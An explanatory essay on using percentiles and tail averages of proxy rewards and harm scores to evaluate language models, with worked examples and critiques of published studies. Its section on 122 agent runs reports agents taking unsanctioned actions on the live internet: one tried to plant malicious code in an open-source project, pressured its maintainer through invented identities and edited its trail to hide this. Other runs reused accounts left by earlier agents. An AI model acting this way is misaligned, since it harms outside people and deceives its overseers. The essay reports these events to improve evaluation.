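# Reading the tails of score distributions when judging whether a language model is aligned

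## What proxy scores and their percentiles measure

A language model is aligned to the extent that its outputs match what people want from it, which is useful answers to ordinary requests and no help with harmful ones. Nobody can read enough outputs to check this by hand, so developers and researchers use software to grade them. A proxy score is an automatic number that stands in for a quality people care about, called the true quality. Zhou (2026) points out in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that almost every benchmark of safety or quality reports the mean of such scores. The rare and extreme scores lie in the tail, the thin end of the distribution, which is usually described with percentiles. A percentile is easy to misread because the reader has to know what the score rewards, whether high or low scores are bad, and which outputs the percentile covers.

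### Where the scores come from

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over the next word (strictly the next token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word). To write an answer, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, computes the distribution again and repeats until the answer ends. Because the draws are random, a model can refuse a prompt the first time and give detailed instructions when the same prompt is sent again. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1.0 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely token and so normally returns the same answer every time. A model therefore has a distribution of answers to each prompt,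 and any one answer is a single draw from it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts a language model's distribution of answers towards those people prefer. People first compare several answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. That number is a proxy reward, a proxy score on which higher should mean better.

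Proxy rewards have no natural unit. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) rescaled its reward model so that answers from the starting model had mean 0 and variance 1. If the rescaled rewards followed a bell curve, a reward of 2.3 would be higher than the rewards for about 99% of the starting model's answers. A reward of 2.3 from another model that hasn't been rescaled could be very good or very bad.

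Training on the reward alone would let the language model drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. RLHF therefore usually charges for drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer drawn from the model in training $\pi$, $r$ the proxy reward, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is the model before optimisation. When a developer runs RLHF on a model that already follows instructions, the reference is usually a frozen copy from the start of the run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common choice, though an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning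 can also serve as the reference.

The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the log-probability under the new model minus the log-probability under the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

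If the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and the new model gives one of them nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the new model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand tries, the divergence is 6.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 1,000).

With harm scores, by contrast, higher is worse. They come from a judge, which may be a small classifier or another language model. Zhou used Detoxify, a classifier that returns the probability that a passage is toxic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used the judge that comes with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, such as a request for an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. This judge can return only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored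 at least 0.75.

Given such a cut-off, each prompt has a harm probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it counts as harmful. If 3 of 10,000 sampled answers count as harmful, the estimate is 0.0003. Angell and colleagues call this query risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it elicitation probability.

### Percentiles, tail averages and tail weight

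If 1,000 toxicity scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the 990th is the 99th percentile, or 0.99 quantile, which is the value that 99% of the scores do not exceed. A percentile gives the severity at a chosen rarity, whereas a harm probability gives the rarity of scores past a chosen severity cut-off. The difference matters when a judge's scores are coarse. If 99.5% of answers score exactly 0 on the StrongREJECT scale, the 99th percentile is also 0, however bad the remaining answers are, but the harm probability can still count them.

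A percentile also doesn't reflect how extreme the scores beyond it are. If the ten highest of those 1,000 toxicity scores rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the 99th percentile would not change. The tail average would rise, because it is the mean of the scores beyond a chosen percentile on the bad side. The measure comes from finance, where it is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or tail value-at-risk (TVaR). In a pilot run on 2,000 prompts, Zhou measured a mean toxicity of 0.0027 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a tail average of 0.0206 over the worst tenth of its outputs. The worst tenth therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total toxicity in the run.

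How quickly do scores thin out beyond the percentile? A light tail thins out at least exponentially fast, and a heavy tail more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard formal condition for a heavy tail:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for all } t>0$$

Distributions with the same 99th percentile can have very different tails. If one case in 100 scores above some value $q$, the share scoring above $2q$ is about one in 600,000 for a bell curve centred on zero, one in 10,000 for an exponential distribution that starts at zero, and one in 400 for a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^2$. A score with a ceiling, such as a toxicity probability, which cannot exceed 1, cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Tail weight therefore matters mostly for proxy rewards, which usually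 have no fixed ceiling.

### Which end of which score

"The tail" can mean several different groups of outputs, and results about one of them do not carry over to the others.

The highest proxy rewards go both to excellent answers and to answers that the scorer overrates. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error term, so an answer with true quality 3 and no error gets the same reward as a worthless answer with an error of 3. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Rewards rose as the language model in training produced more and more apologies, but the run collapsed. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) locates the main weakness of reward models among these high-scoring responses, where the scorer has to separate excellent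 responses from merely great ones. A high 99th percentile of proxy reward is therefore a good sign only to the extent that the scorer is accurate at high rewards. That accuracy matters more with methods that seek out high rewards, such as best-of-n (draw n answers, keep the one with the highest reward).

The bottom of a proxy reward distribution contains outputs that the reward model rates as poor, such as garbled text, answers to a different question, and perhaps curt refusals if the people who supplied the comparisons preferred help. Errors occur in this tail too, since a negative error term can give a sound answer a low score.

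The outputs with the highest harm scores are those that a judge has marked as harmful, some of them wrongly. They are not necessarily the outputs with the lowest proxy rewards. For example, a well-written fraudulent email would get a high harm score, but a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness might also give it a high reward. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem deserves a low reward but is harmless.

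Tail value-at-risk averages the worst scores, but papers differ on whether the worst scores are the lowest or the highest. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) arranges all its scores so that larger is better, so its tail value-at-risk averages the lowest scores, and a small value marks a risky model. Zhou uses the same name for the average of toxicity scores above the 90th percentile, where a large value is bad. Someone who compared the two numbers without checking the direction would rank the models backwards.

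### Which outputs the percentile covers

A percentile is always relative to a population of scores. Angell and colleagues distinguish between looking for harm across the distribution of inputs that people send and across the distribution of outputs that a model gives to any one input. A tester can vary the prompts and take one answer to each, hold one prompt fixed and draw many answers, or do both and pool the results. The invented harm scores below show how much the percentiles depend on this choice.

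| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The 90th percentile here is the smallest score with at least 90% of the scores at or below it. A tester who draws only the first answer to each prompt gets scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, so the 90th percentile is 0.30. For a tester who studies only prompt B, it is 0.90. When all twelve scores are pooled, it is 0.45, because eleven of the twelve are at or below that value.

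The pooled figure comes from prompt C, where every answer is mildly bad. The one alarming answer, to prompt B, lies beyond the percentile and does not affect it. If the tester with one answer per prompt had drawn the fourth answer in every row, the result would have been 0.90 instead of 0.30. A single sample from prompt B has a one in four chance of being the bad answer, and real failures are often far rarer than that.

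The percentile over prompts can also be calculated from each prompt's harm probability instead of a single score per prompt. With a cut-off of 0.75, the estimated harm probabilities in the table are 0 for prompt A, 0.25 for prompt B and 0 for prompt C, so the 90th percentile is 0.25. This is a probability of harmful output, not a toxicity level. Jones and colleagues use percentiles of this kind.

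Published work uses all of these designs. Zhou took one completion for each of 30,000 prompts, and Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 prompts. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) take percentiles of proxy reward within the answers to a single prompt, and observe that a defect confined to the top percentile can shift an average by too little for any benchmark to detect. Within-prompt percentiles also suit proxy rewards because reward models are trained on human comparisons between answers to the same prompt. This training does little to make scores comparable across prompts, such as a request for a poem and a tax question. When rewards from different prompts are pooled, the top percentile may therefore partly reflect which prompts tend to get high scores.

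The right population of answers for a safety question depends on the use the tester has in mind. If millions of people each ask something once, a sample of one answer per prompt resembles the traffic, provided the test prompts resemble what people really send. If someone resends one forbidden request until it works, only the answers to that request matter, and a figure pooled across prompts is close to useless.

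### What a percentile amounts to at deployment scale

About one case in 100 scores above the 99th percentile, which adds up to many cases on a large service. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. Today's volume is probably higher, since OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The table assumes one output per message and daily traffic with the same score distribution as the test.

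| Percentile | Share beyond it | Outputs beyond it per day, at 1 million a day | At 2,627 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 262.7 million |
| 99th | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 26.27 million |
| 99.99th | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 262,700 |
| 99.9999th | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 2,627 |

An output can lie beyond a percentile without being harmful. If the 99.99th percentile of a toxicity score is 0.02, the hundred outputs a day that score above it may all be harmless. The table shows only how many chances a severe failure of a given rarity has to occur.

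Jones and colleagues use the same correspondence for prompts. The 99th percentile of harm probability is roughly what to expect from the worst of 100 prompts, the 99.99th from the worst of 10,000, and the 99.9999th from the worst prompt in a deployment of a million.

If a model produces a million independent outputs a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the expected number of failures is one a day. The probability of at least one failure on a given day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 63%. In a footnote on this case, Angell and colleagues treat this probability as roughly equal to the expected count, an approximation that works only when both are small. The error matters little in practice, because the probability of at least one failure reaches 95% after three such days.

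Test sets are small, usually hundreds to thousands of queries according to Jones and colleagues. With 1,000 scored outputs, a tester has ten scores beyond the 99th percentile, one beyond the 99.9th and none beyond the 99.99th. A test of that size has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million outputs.

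## How an average hides the tail, and what comparisons of models show

Suppose three models answer the same large set of prompts, and a judge gives every answer a harm score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Model A scores 0.02 every time. Model B scores 1 on 2% of its answers and 0 on the others. Model C scores 1 on 0.5% of its answers and about 0.015 on the others. Each model has a mean harm score of 0.02, so a benchmark that published only means would show a tie.

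| Model | Mean | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.51 |

The last column is a tail average. All of B's worst 1% of answers score 1. Half of C's worst 1% score 1 and half score 0.015, so their average is 0.51.

A single percentile can be as misleading as the mean. B fails most often, but it would look best at the 90th or 95th percentile because its failures all lie above the 98th and the rest of its answers score 0. B's failures show up at the 99th percentile, but there C looks best because its failures start only at the 99.5th. In a million answers, C would still produce 5,000 with the worst possible score.

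Tail averages do better here because they include everything beyond the chosen percentile. A ranks first, C second and B last whether the tail is the worst 1% of answers, the worst 5% (0.02, 0.11 and 0.40) or the worst 10% (0.02, 0.06 and 0.20). The size of the tail still matters at the extremes, since B and C tie at 1 in the worst 0.5% of answers, and all three models tie again at 0.02 if the tail is the whole distribution.

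The mean is the right summary if harm is proportional to the score, so that fifty answers scored 0.02 do as much damage as one scored 1. That might be roughly true for rudeness, but it is hard to believe for help with a weapon, where a score of 0.02 probably means the judge found nothing wrong.

A failure rate is also an average. If a tester labels every score above a cut-off 1 and every other score 0, the mean of the labels is the share of answers that fail. That share is 0% for A, 2% for B and 0.5% for C, so this average does separate the three models. But it doesn't measure how severe the failures are, and it depends on the cut-off being sensible.

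### How much a low mean rules out

A low mean does limit how often bad scores can occur. Harm scores on this scale can't be negative. Answers that score at least $\tau$ therefore add at least $\tau$ times their share to the mean, and no other answer can pull the mean back down. Dividing by $\tau$ gives Markov's inequality, where $Z$ is the score of a random answer:

$$\Pr(Z\ge\tau)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\tau}$$

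If the mean score is 0.02, at most 4% of answers can score 0.5 or more, and at most 2% can score 1. Exactly 2% of Model B's answers score 1.

The mean alone gives no better guarantee than this. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove the point for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a new task. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Developers often guard against this by limiting the average loss of safety over a set of test examples. Entesari and Fazlyab let $Z$ be the loss of safety on one example, and assume that it is never negative. They then pick a limit $\mu$ on the mean, a threshold $\tau$ larger than $\mu$ beyond which the loss is unacceptable, and a share $\alpha$ of examples. If $\alpha\tau<\mu$, there is a distribution of $Z$ with

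$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\mu \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(Z>\tau)\ge\alpha .$$

We only need to construct one such distribution. Let $Z$ equal $\tau+\eta$ with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, where $\eta>0$ is small enough that $\alpha(\tau+\eta)\le\mu$. Such an $\eta$ exists because $\alpha\tau<\mu$. The mean is $\alpha(\tau+\eta)$, which is within the limit $\mu$, and a share $\alpha$ of the examples exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

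A model can keep its mean score within a limit of 0.02 while scoring above a threshold of 0.5 on any share of answers below 4%. For example, a model that scores 0.51 on 3.9% of answers and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.0199, the same as a model that scores 0.0199 on every answer.

The smaller the mean, the more useful the limit, but in practice a mean can rule out common failures and not rare ones. With a mean toxicity of 0.0027, at most ten of the 2,000 completions in Zhou's pilot can have scored 0.5 or more, which is a useful limit for a test set. On a service with a million outputs a day, the same mean would allow 5,400 such outputs. To guarantee fewer than one in a million, the mean would have to stay below 0.0000005, and a classifier that scored perfectly clean text at 0.0001 would push it far above that.

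Markov's inequality no longer limits the tail if scores can be negative. Entesari and Fazlyab measure the loss of safety as the drop in the log-probability of a desired safe answer after fine-tuning, which is negative when fine-tuning makes that answer more likely. If the log-probability falls by 2 nats on half of the examples and rises by 2 nats on the other half, the average change is zero, even though the safe answer has become about one-seventh as likely on half of them. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore train with a limit on the share of examples whose drop exceeds a threshold, which amounts to a limit on a percentile.

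### The worst of 25 answers

Researchers have reported tail measures for language models since at least 2020. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how easily the models of the time produced toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, drawing equal numbers from four bands of toxicity because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored both the prompts and the models' continuations from 0 to 1, with higher scores worse.

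RealToxicityPrompts sampled 25 short continuations for each prompt and kept the highest toxicity score. The average of these maxima over all prompts, called the expected maximum toxicity, measures severity. The paper also reported the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more, which measures frequency.

Across five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, the expected maximum toxicity score for non-toxic prompts was between 0.49 and 0.58, and between 44% and 60% of these prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. For toxic prompts, the expected maximum was between 0.71 and 0.78.

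GPT-2 would have looked much less toxic in a test with one continuation per prompt. With 25 continuations per prompt, it produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of only about 2.6% per continuation would produce this figure, since $1-(1-0.026)^{25}\approx 0.48$. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average rate was somewhat higher.

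The maximum of 25 draws is on average at about the 96th percentile of a prompt's scores, so this metric reflects the tail. For the three invented models at the start of this section, the expected maximum over 25 answers would be 0.02 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.13 for C, which ranks them in the same order as the tail average.

Expected maximum toxicity grows with the number of samples. When Gehman and colleagues let GPT-2 write without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. Two such figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of samples. In the same study, PPLM, which steers the model away from toxicity as it writes, had the lowest expected maximum on non-toxic prompts (0.32, against 0.51 for plain GPT-2). But PPLM was so slow that they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, which by itself tends to lower the maximum.

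The metric also averages over prompts, so two prompts with maxima of 0.01 and 0.99 have the same expected maximum as two that both reach 0.5. An average over 100,000 prompts doesn't reveal that, for 1,225 of them, each of the five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were innocuous text that contained an opening quotation mark or ended in a phrase like "full of".

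### Win rates

Leaderboards often rank models by mean win rate, which measures how often a model's score beats its rivals' scores. It ignores the size of wins and losses. A model that wins nine comparisons narrowly and loses the tenth by a huge margin has a win rate of 90%.

Nitsure and colleagues compared this ranking with rankings that take the tail into account. They used 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions and combined eight automatic quality metrics into one score per answer, with higher scores being better. They then ranked the models in two ways. The first compares percentiles, and a model is better if it has the higher score at every percentile. The second compares tail averages, and a model is better if its worst $p$ per cent of answers have the higher average for every $p$.

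The tail averages separated the models better than the percentile curves, which gave no clear order. Similarly, the percentile curves of the invented models A, B and C cross, but their tail averages give the order A, C, B at every tail size, except for ties at the smallest and largest sizes.

Flan-T5, an open model from Google, came sixth by mean win rate and close to last in every other ranking that Nitsure and colleagues tried. They conclude that choosing a model by win rate is risky. This is good evidence against win rates but weaker evidence against averages, because a mean win rate isn't an average score. A mean of the combined scores would have reflected how bad Flan-T5's bad answers were. Under the tail-average ranking, a model that beats another at every tail size must also have at least as high a mean, because the largest "tail" is the whole distribution.

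Nitsure and colleagues also checked their rankings against scores from ChatGPT, as a stand-in for human opinion. The tail-based ranking agreed fairly well with ChatGPT's (a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75), but the ranking by win rate did not. The check is partly circular, because they used the same tail-based method to turn ChatGPT's scores into a ranking.

In their second experiment, on toxicity, five open models each wrote about 200,000 continuations of toxic and non-toxic prompts. The choice between percentiles and tail averages made less difference here, since both gave the same ranking, with MosaicML's MPT 30B first and Llama 2 70B last. The text given to the classifier mattered more. Falcon 40B came fourth when the classifier read only the continuation, and second when it read the prompt and the continuation together.

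### Testing the claim that means miss the worst cases

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) has a more direct comparison, because it reports both an average and a tail average of the same score for the same models. The researchers argue that averages and win rates conceal rare, severe failures. To test this, they gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and collected one answer per prompt from each. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) then judged every answer without knowing which model had written it. The judges rated bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and factual unreliability, each from 0 to 1, with higher ratings worse.

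Two steps in the scoring give extra weight to severe ratings. The formula that merges the three judges lies between an average and a maximum. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 0.9, the merged rating is 0.68, where a plain average would be 0.3. Abhishek and colleagues then add up the four kinds of harm on a logarithmic scale to get what they call cumulative log-risk:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i)$$

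Here $h_i$ is the merged rating for one kind of harm. A tiny constant, omitted from the formula, keeps the logarithm finite when a rating reaches 1. A rating of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, a rating of 0.9 adds 2.3, and a rating of 0.99 adds 4.6. Each model gets two scores, the mean of $L$ over all prompts and the tail average over the worst 5%, which is about 45 prompts.

| Model | Mean log-risk | Rank | Average of the worst 5% | Rank |
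|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1 | 1.689 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 2 | 3.782 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3 | 3.499 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 4 | 3.868 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 5 | 3.895 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 6 | 4.519 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 7 | 5.286 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 8 | 5.735 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 9 | 5.988 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 10 | 7.934 | 10 |
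| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 11 | 8.397 | 11 |

The figures reported by Abhishek and colleagues don't support their conclusion that worst-case harm is "largely invisible" to evaluation by mean scores. Ranking the models by mean predicts their ranking by tail almost perfectly. The two orders differ only by a swap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the rank correlation is about 0.99 (1 would be an identical order).

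They also write that the tail average separates the models far more than the mean does, which is true only in absolute units. The gap between the best and the worst model is 6.7 on the tail average and 2.0 on the mean, but tail averages are larger numbers. In relative terms the mean separates the models more, since the worst model's mean is about 13.6 times the best model's, while its tail average is about 5.0 times as large.

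No pair of models in the table supports the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Wherever one model's tail average is at least double another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as large.

Abhishek and colleagues give gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as an example of a decision that the tail average would reverse, but gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek-Chat eighth on both the mean and the tail average. Their means are similar, and their tail averages differ by 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so it is unclear which model has the worse tail. The one pair that does change places, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, is also close, and the intervals around their tail averages overlap heavily.

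Switching to the mean changed the ranking by the equivalent of one swap between neighbouring models, and other choices in the study changed it at least as much. Using the worst 10% or the worst 2.5% of prompts instead of the worst 5% had an effect of the same size. Leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge, both of which were also among the models being evaluated, reversed the order of three pairs of models.

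The means track the tails so closely here partly because each mean includes the tail. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst 5% of prompts account for a little over half of the total log-risk, and even for Llama 3.1 405B they account for about a fifth. The logarithmic scale strengthens this effect by stretching the severe ratings. The models also differ a great deal in overall harmfulness, and a model that does badly on ordinary prompts in this set tends to do badly on the worst ones too. Models A, B and C were constructed to have identical means, which is rare among real models.

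### Where means and tails did come apart

Comparing kinds of harm in the same data gives a better example of what a mean can miss. Factual unreliability had a higher mean rating than bias in all 11 models, but in nine of them bias had the higher average over its worst 5% of prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, bias had the lowest mean of the four kinds of harm (0.021, against 0.052 for unreliability) and the highest tail average (0.39, against 0.32). A developer who used the means to decide what to fix first would have worked on factual reliability and left bias until last, even though bias had the most severe failures.

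Abhishek and colleagues calculate the two ratings differently, so some of the difference in the tails may come from the formula. The bias rating can rise by up to half when the bias is explicit or affects several groups at once, while the unreliability rating has no such multiplier. Abhishek and colleagues also warn against treating the ratings as measures of how much each kind of harm matters in the world.

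Zhou tested whether models with equal means can have different tails, using toxicity scores from four open models on 30,000 prompts each. The test required proof that two models were practically the same, within limits set before the main runs, which is stricter than most comparisons because they only test for a difference. Mistral-Nemo differed clearly from the other three models on both the mean and the tail average, which covers the worst 10% of scores. Of the remaining three pairs, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B matched on both measures, while the other two pairs matched on the mean but failed the test on the tail average.

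Those two pairs are the closest match in these studies to models A, B and C, but they are a weak case. The estimated differences between their tail averages were small, and the pairs failed because the uncertainty around those estimates was too wide to rule out larger differences. Both pairs passed when Zhou doubled the permitted differences. Although the means matched, the data showed neither that the tails matched nor that they were far apart.

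Together with *SHARP*, this suggests that a table of means usually ranks clearly different models correctly, including by their tails. Means are least informative when models are close, as competing models of the same generation often are.

### Severity and exclusion thresholds

A tail average can be useful even if it leaves the ranking unchanged, because it shows how severe the worst failures are. Abhishek and colleagues also combine their four ratings into a single harm score that cannot exceed 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best mean and the best tail average of the 11 models. Its mean is 0.10, which sounds nearly harmless, but its worst 5% of answers average 0.77. A buyer who saw only the ranking or the mean would not learn that one prompt in twenty from this set gets an answer that the judges consider seriously harmful.

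The capped score also barely distinguishes a bad tail from a terrible one, since the other ten models all have tail averages between 0.96 and 0.998. The logarithmic scale addresses this by spreading the same ten models from 3.5 to 8.4, but its numbers are harder to interpret. A model with a tail average of 8.4 is not twice as harmful as one with 4.2 in any sense that matters outside the study.

A second use of the tail average is to exclude models. Abhishek and colleagues propose that an organisation set a maximum tail average and reject every model that exceeds it, regardless of the model's mean. A limit of 4.0 log-risk would admit five of the 11 models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Qwen3-235B, but a limit of 0.6 on the mean would admit the same five. In this set, only a tail limit between 3.50 and 3.78 would give a selection that no limit on the mean could match, because it would admit Gemini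 1.5 Pro and reject Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A tail limit doesn't rely on this pattern continuing. The next model might, like B, have a low mean and a terrible tail, and the limit would catch it. However, the organisation would have to allow for sampling error, since 45 prompts are not many. If it required the whole 95% confidence interval to be below 4.0, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would pass.

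A model that refuses too much can also have a low tail average, because *SHARP* measures only the harm in an answer. A model that declined every sensitive question would score very well. The prompts come from an English-language collection that tests for social bias, mostly from a Western point of view, so everyday traffic would have a different tail.

### Unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. One run can include thousands of decisions, so a rare failure can more easily become serious. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such a case from July 2026. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs across seven models. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations,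 all in 10 of the runs.

The average is 0.16 unsanctioned actions per run. The median and the 90th percentile are both zero, because 92% of the runs had no unsanctioned actions. A reader could not tell from these figures how serious the worst sequence of actions was. In that sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, invented several identities, and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

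Pooling the models also hides differences between them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each, which is too few to call any of them safe. The overall rate of 8% of runs therefore combines a rate of about 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and an unknown rate for the rest.

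According to AISI, most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the count overstates the number of separate incidents. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The usual calculations for rare failures treat runs as independent. When one bad run makes the next more likely, failures cluster, and a rate calculated from one batch of runs can be far off for the next.

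The 8% figure also doesn't carry over to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

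No percentile of the agents' success rate on the challenge would have revealed any of this, because the success rate doesn't measure unsanctioned actions taken along the way. AISI's security team noticed the incident when its general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff counted the actions only after this alert, by going back through the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand.

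## Why optimisation fills the top percentiles of a proxy reward

Developers use proxy rewards to choose which answer to send and to train the model that writes the answers. Both uses move outputs into the top percentiles of the reward, which contain both excellent answers and overrated ones.

### The best of n answers

Suppose we sort every answer a reference model might give to one prompt by proxy reward. Each answer has a rank between 0 and 1, which is the share of answers that score below it. If no two answers tie, the rank of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. With best-of-n, the kept answer ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ answers do, which has probability $u^n$, so its average rank is

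$$\int_0^1 u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Best-of-9 sampling therefore selects a response at the 90th percentile of scores on average, and best-of-99 one at the 99th. This is true of any scorer with continuous scores, however bad, even one that assigns scores at random.

The KL divergence has a similar formula. Selection makes an answer at rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$, which is $n$ at the very top. The average logarithm of this factor over the kept answers is

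$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This formula is in general an upper bound, as Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, although researchers have often treated it as exact. It is exact if rewards are continuous and no two answers have the same reward. Ties can make the true divergence smaller. For example, the divergence would be zero if every answer got the same reward, because selection would change nothing.

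| n | Average rank of the kept answer | KL (nats) | Chance that it is in the reference model's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile | 0 | 1% |
| 9 | 90th | 1.31 | 9% |
| 99 | 99th | 3.61 | 63% |
| 999 | 99.9th | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

Moving up from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th, or from the 99.9th to the 99.99th, takes ten times as many samples but adds only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence. A model with a modest KL divergence from the reference model can therefore produce outputs that the reference model would rarely have produced.

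### Training as reweighting

RLHF gets a similar result without drawing extra answers for each request. The objective in the first section, which rewards high scores and charges for drift, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta=0.5$, if one answer's reward is 2 points higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 55. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the new model's rewards follow the same distribution shifted up by $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.43$, half of the new model's answers score above the reference model's 99th percentile, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 2.7 nats.

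Real training runs fall short of this solution. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well below it.

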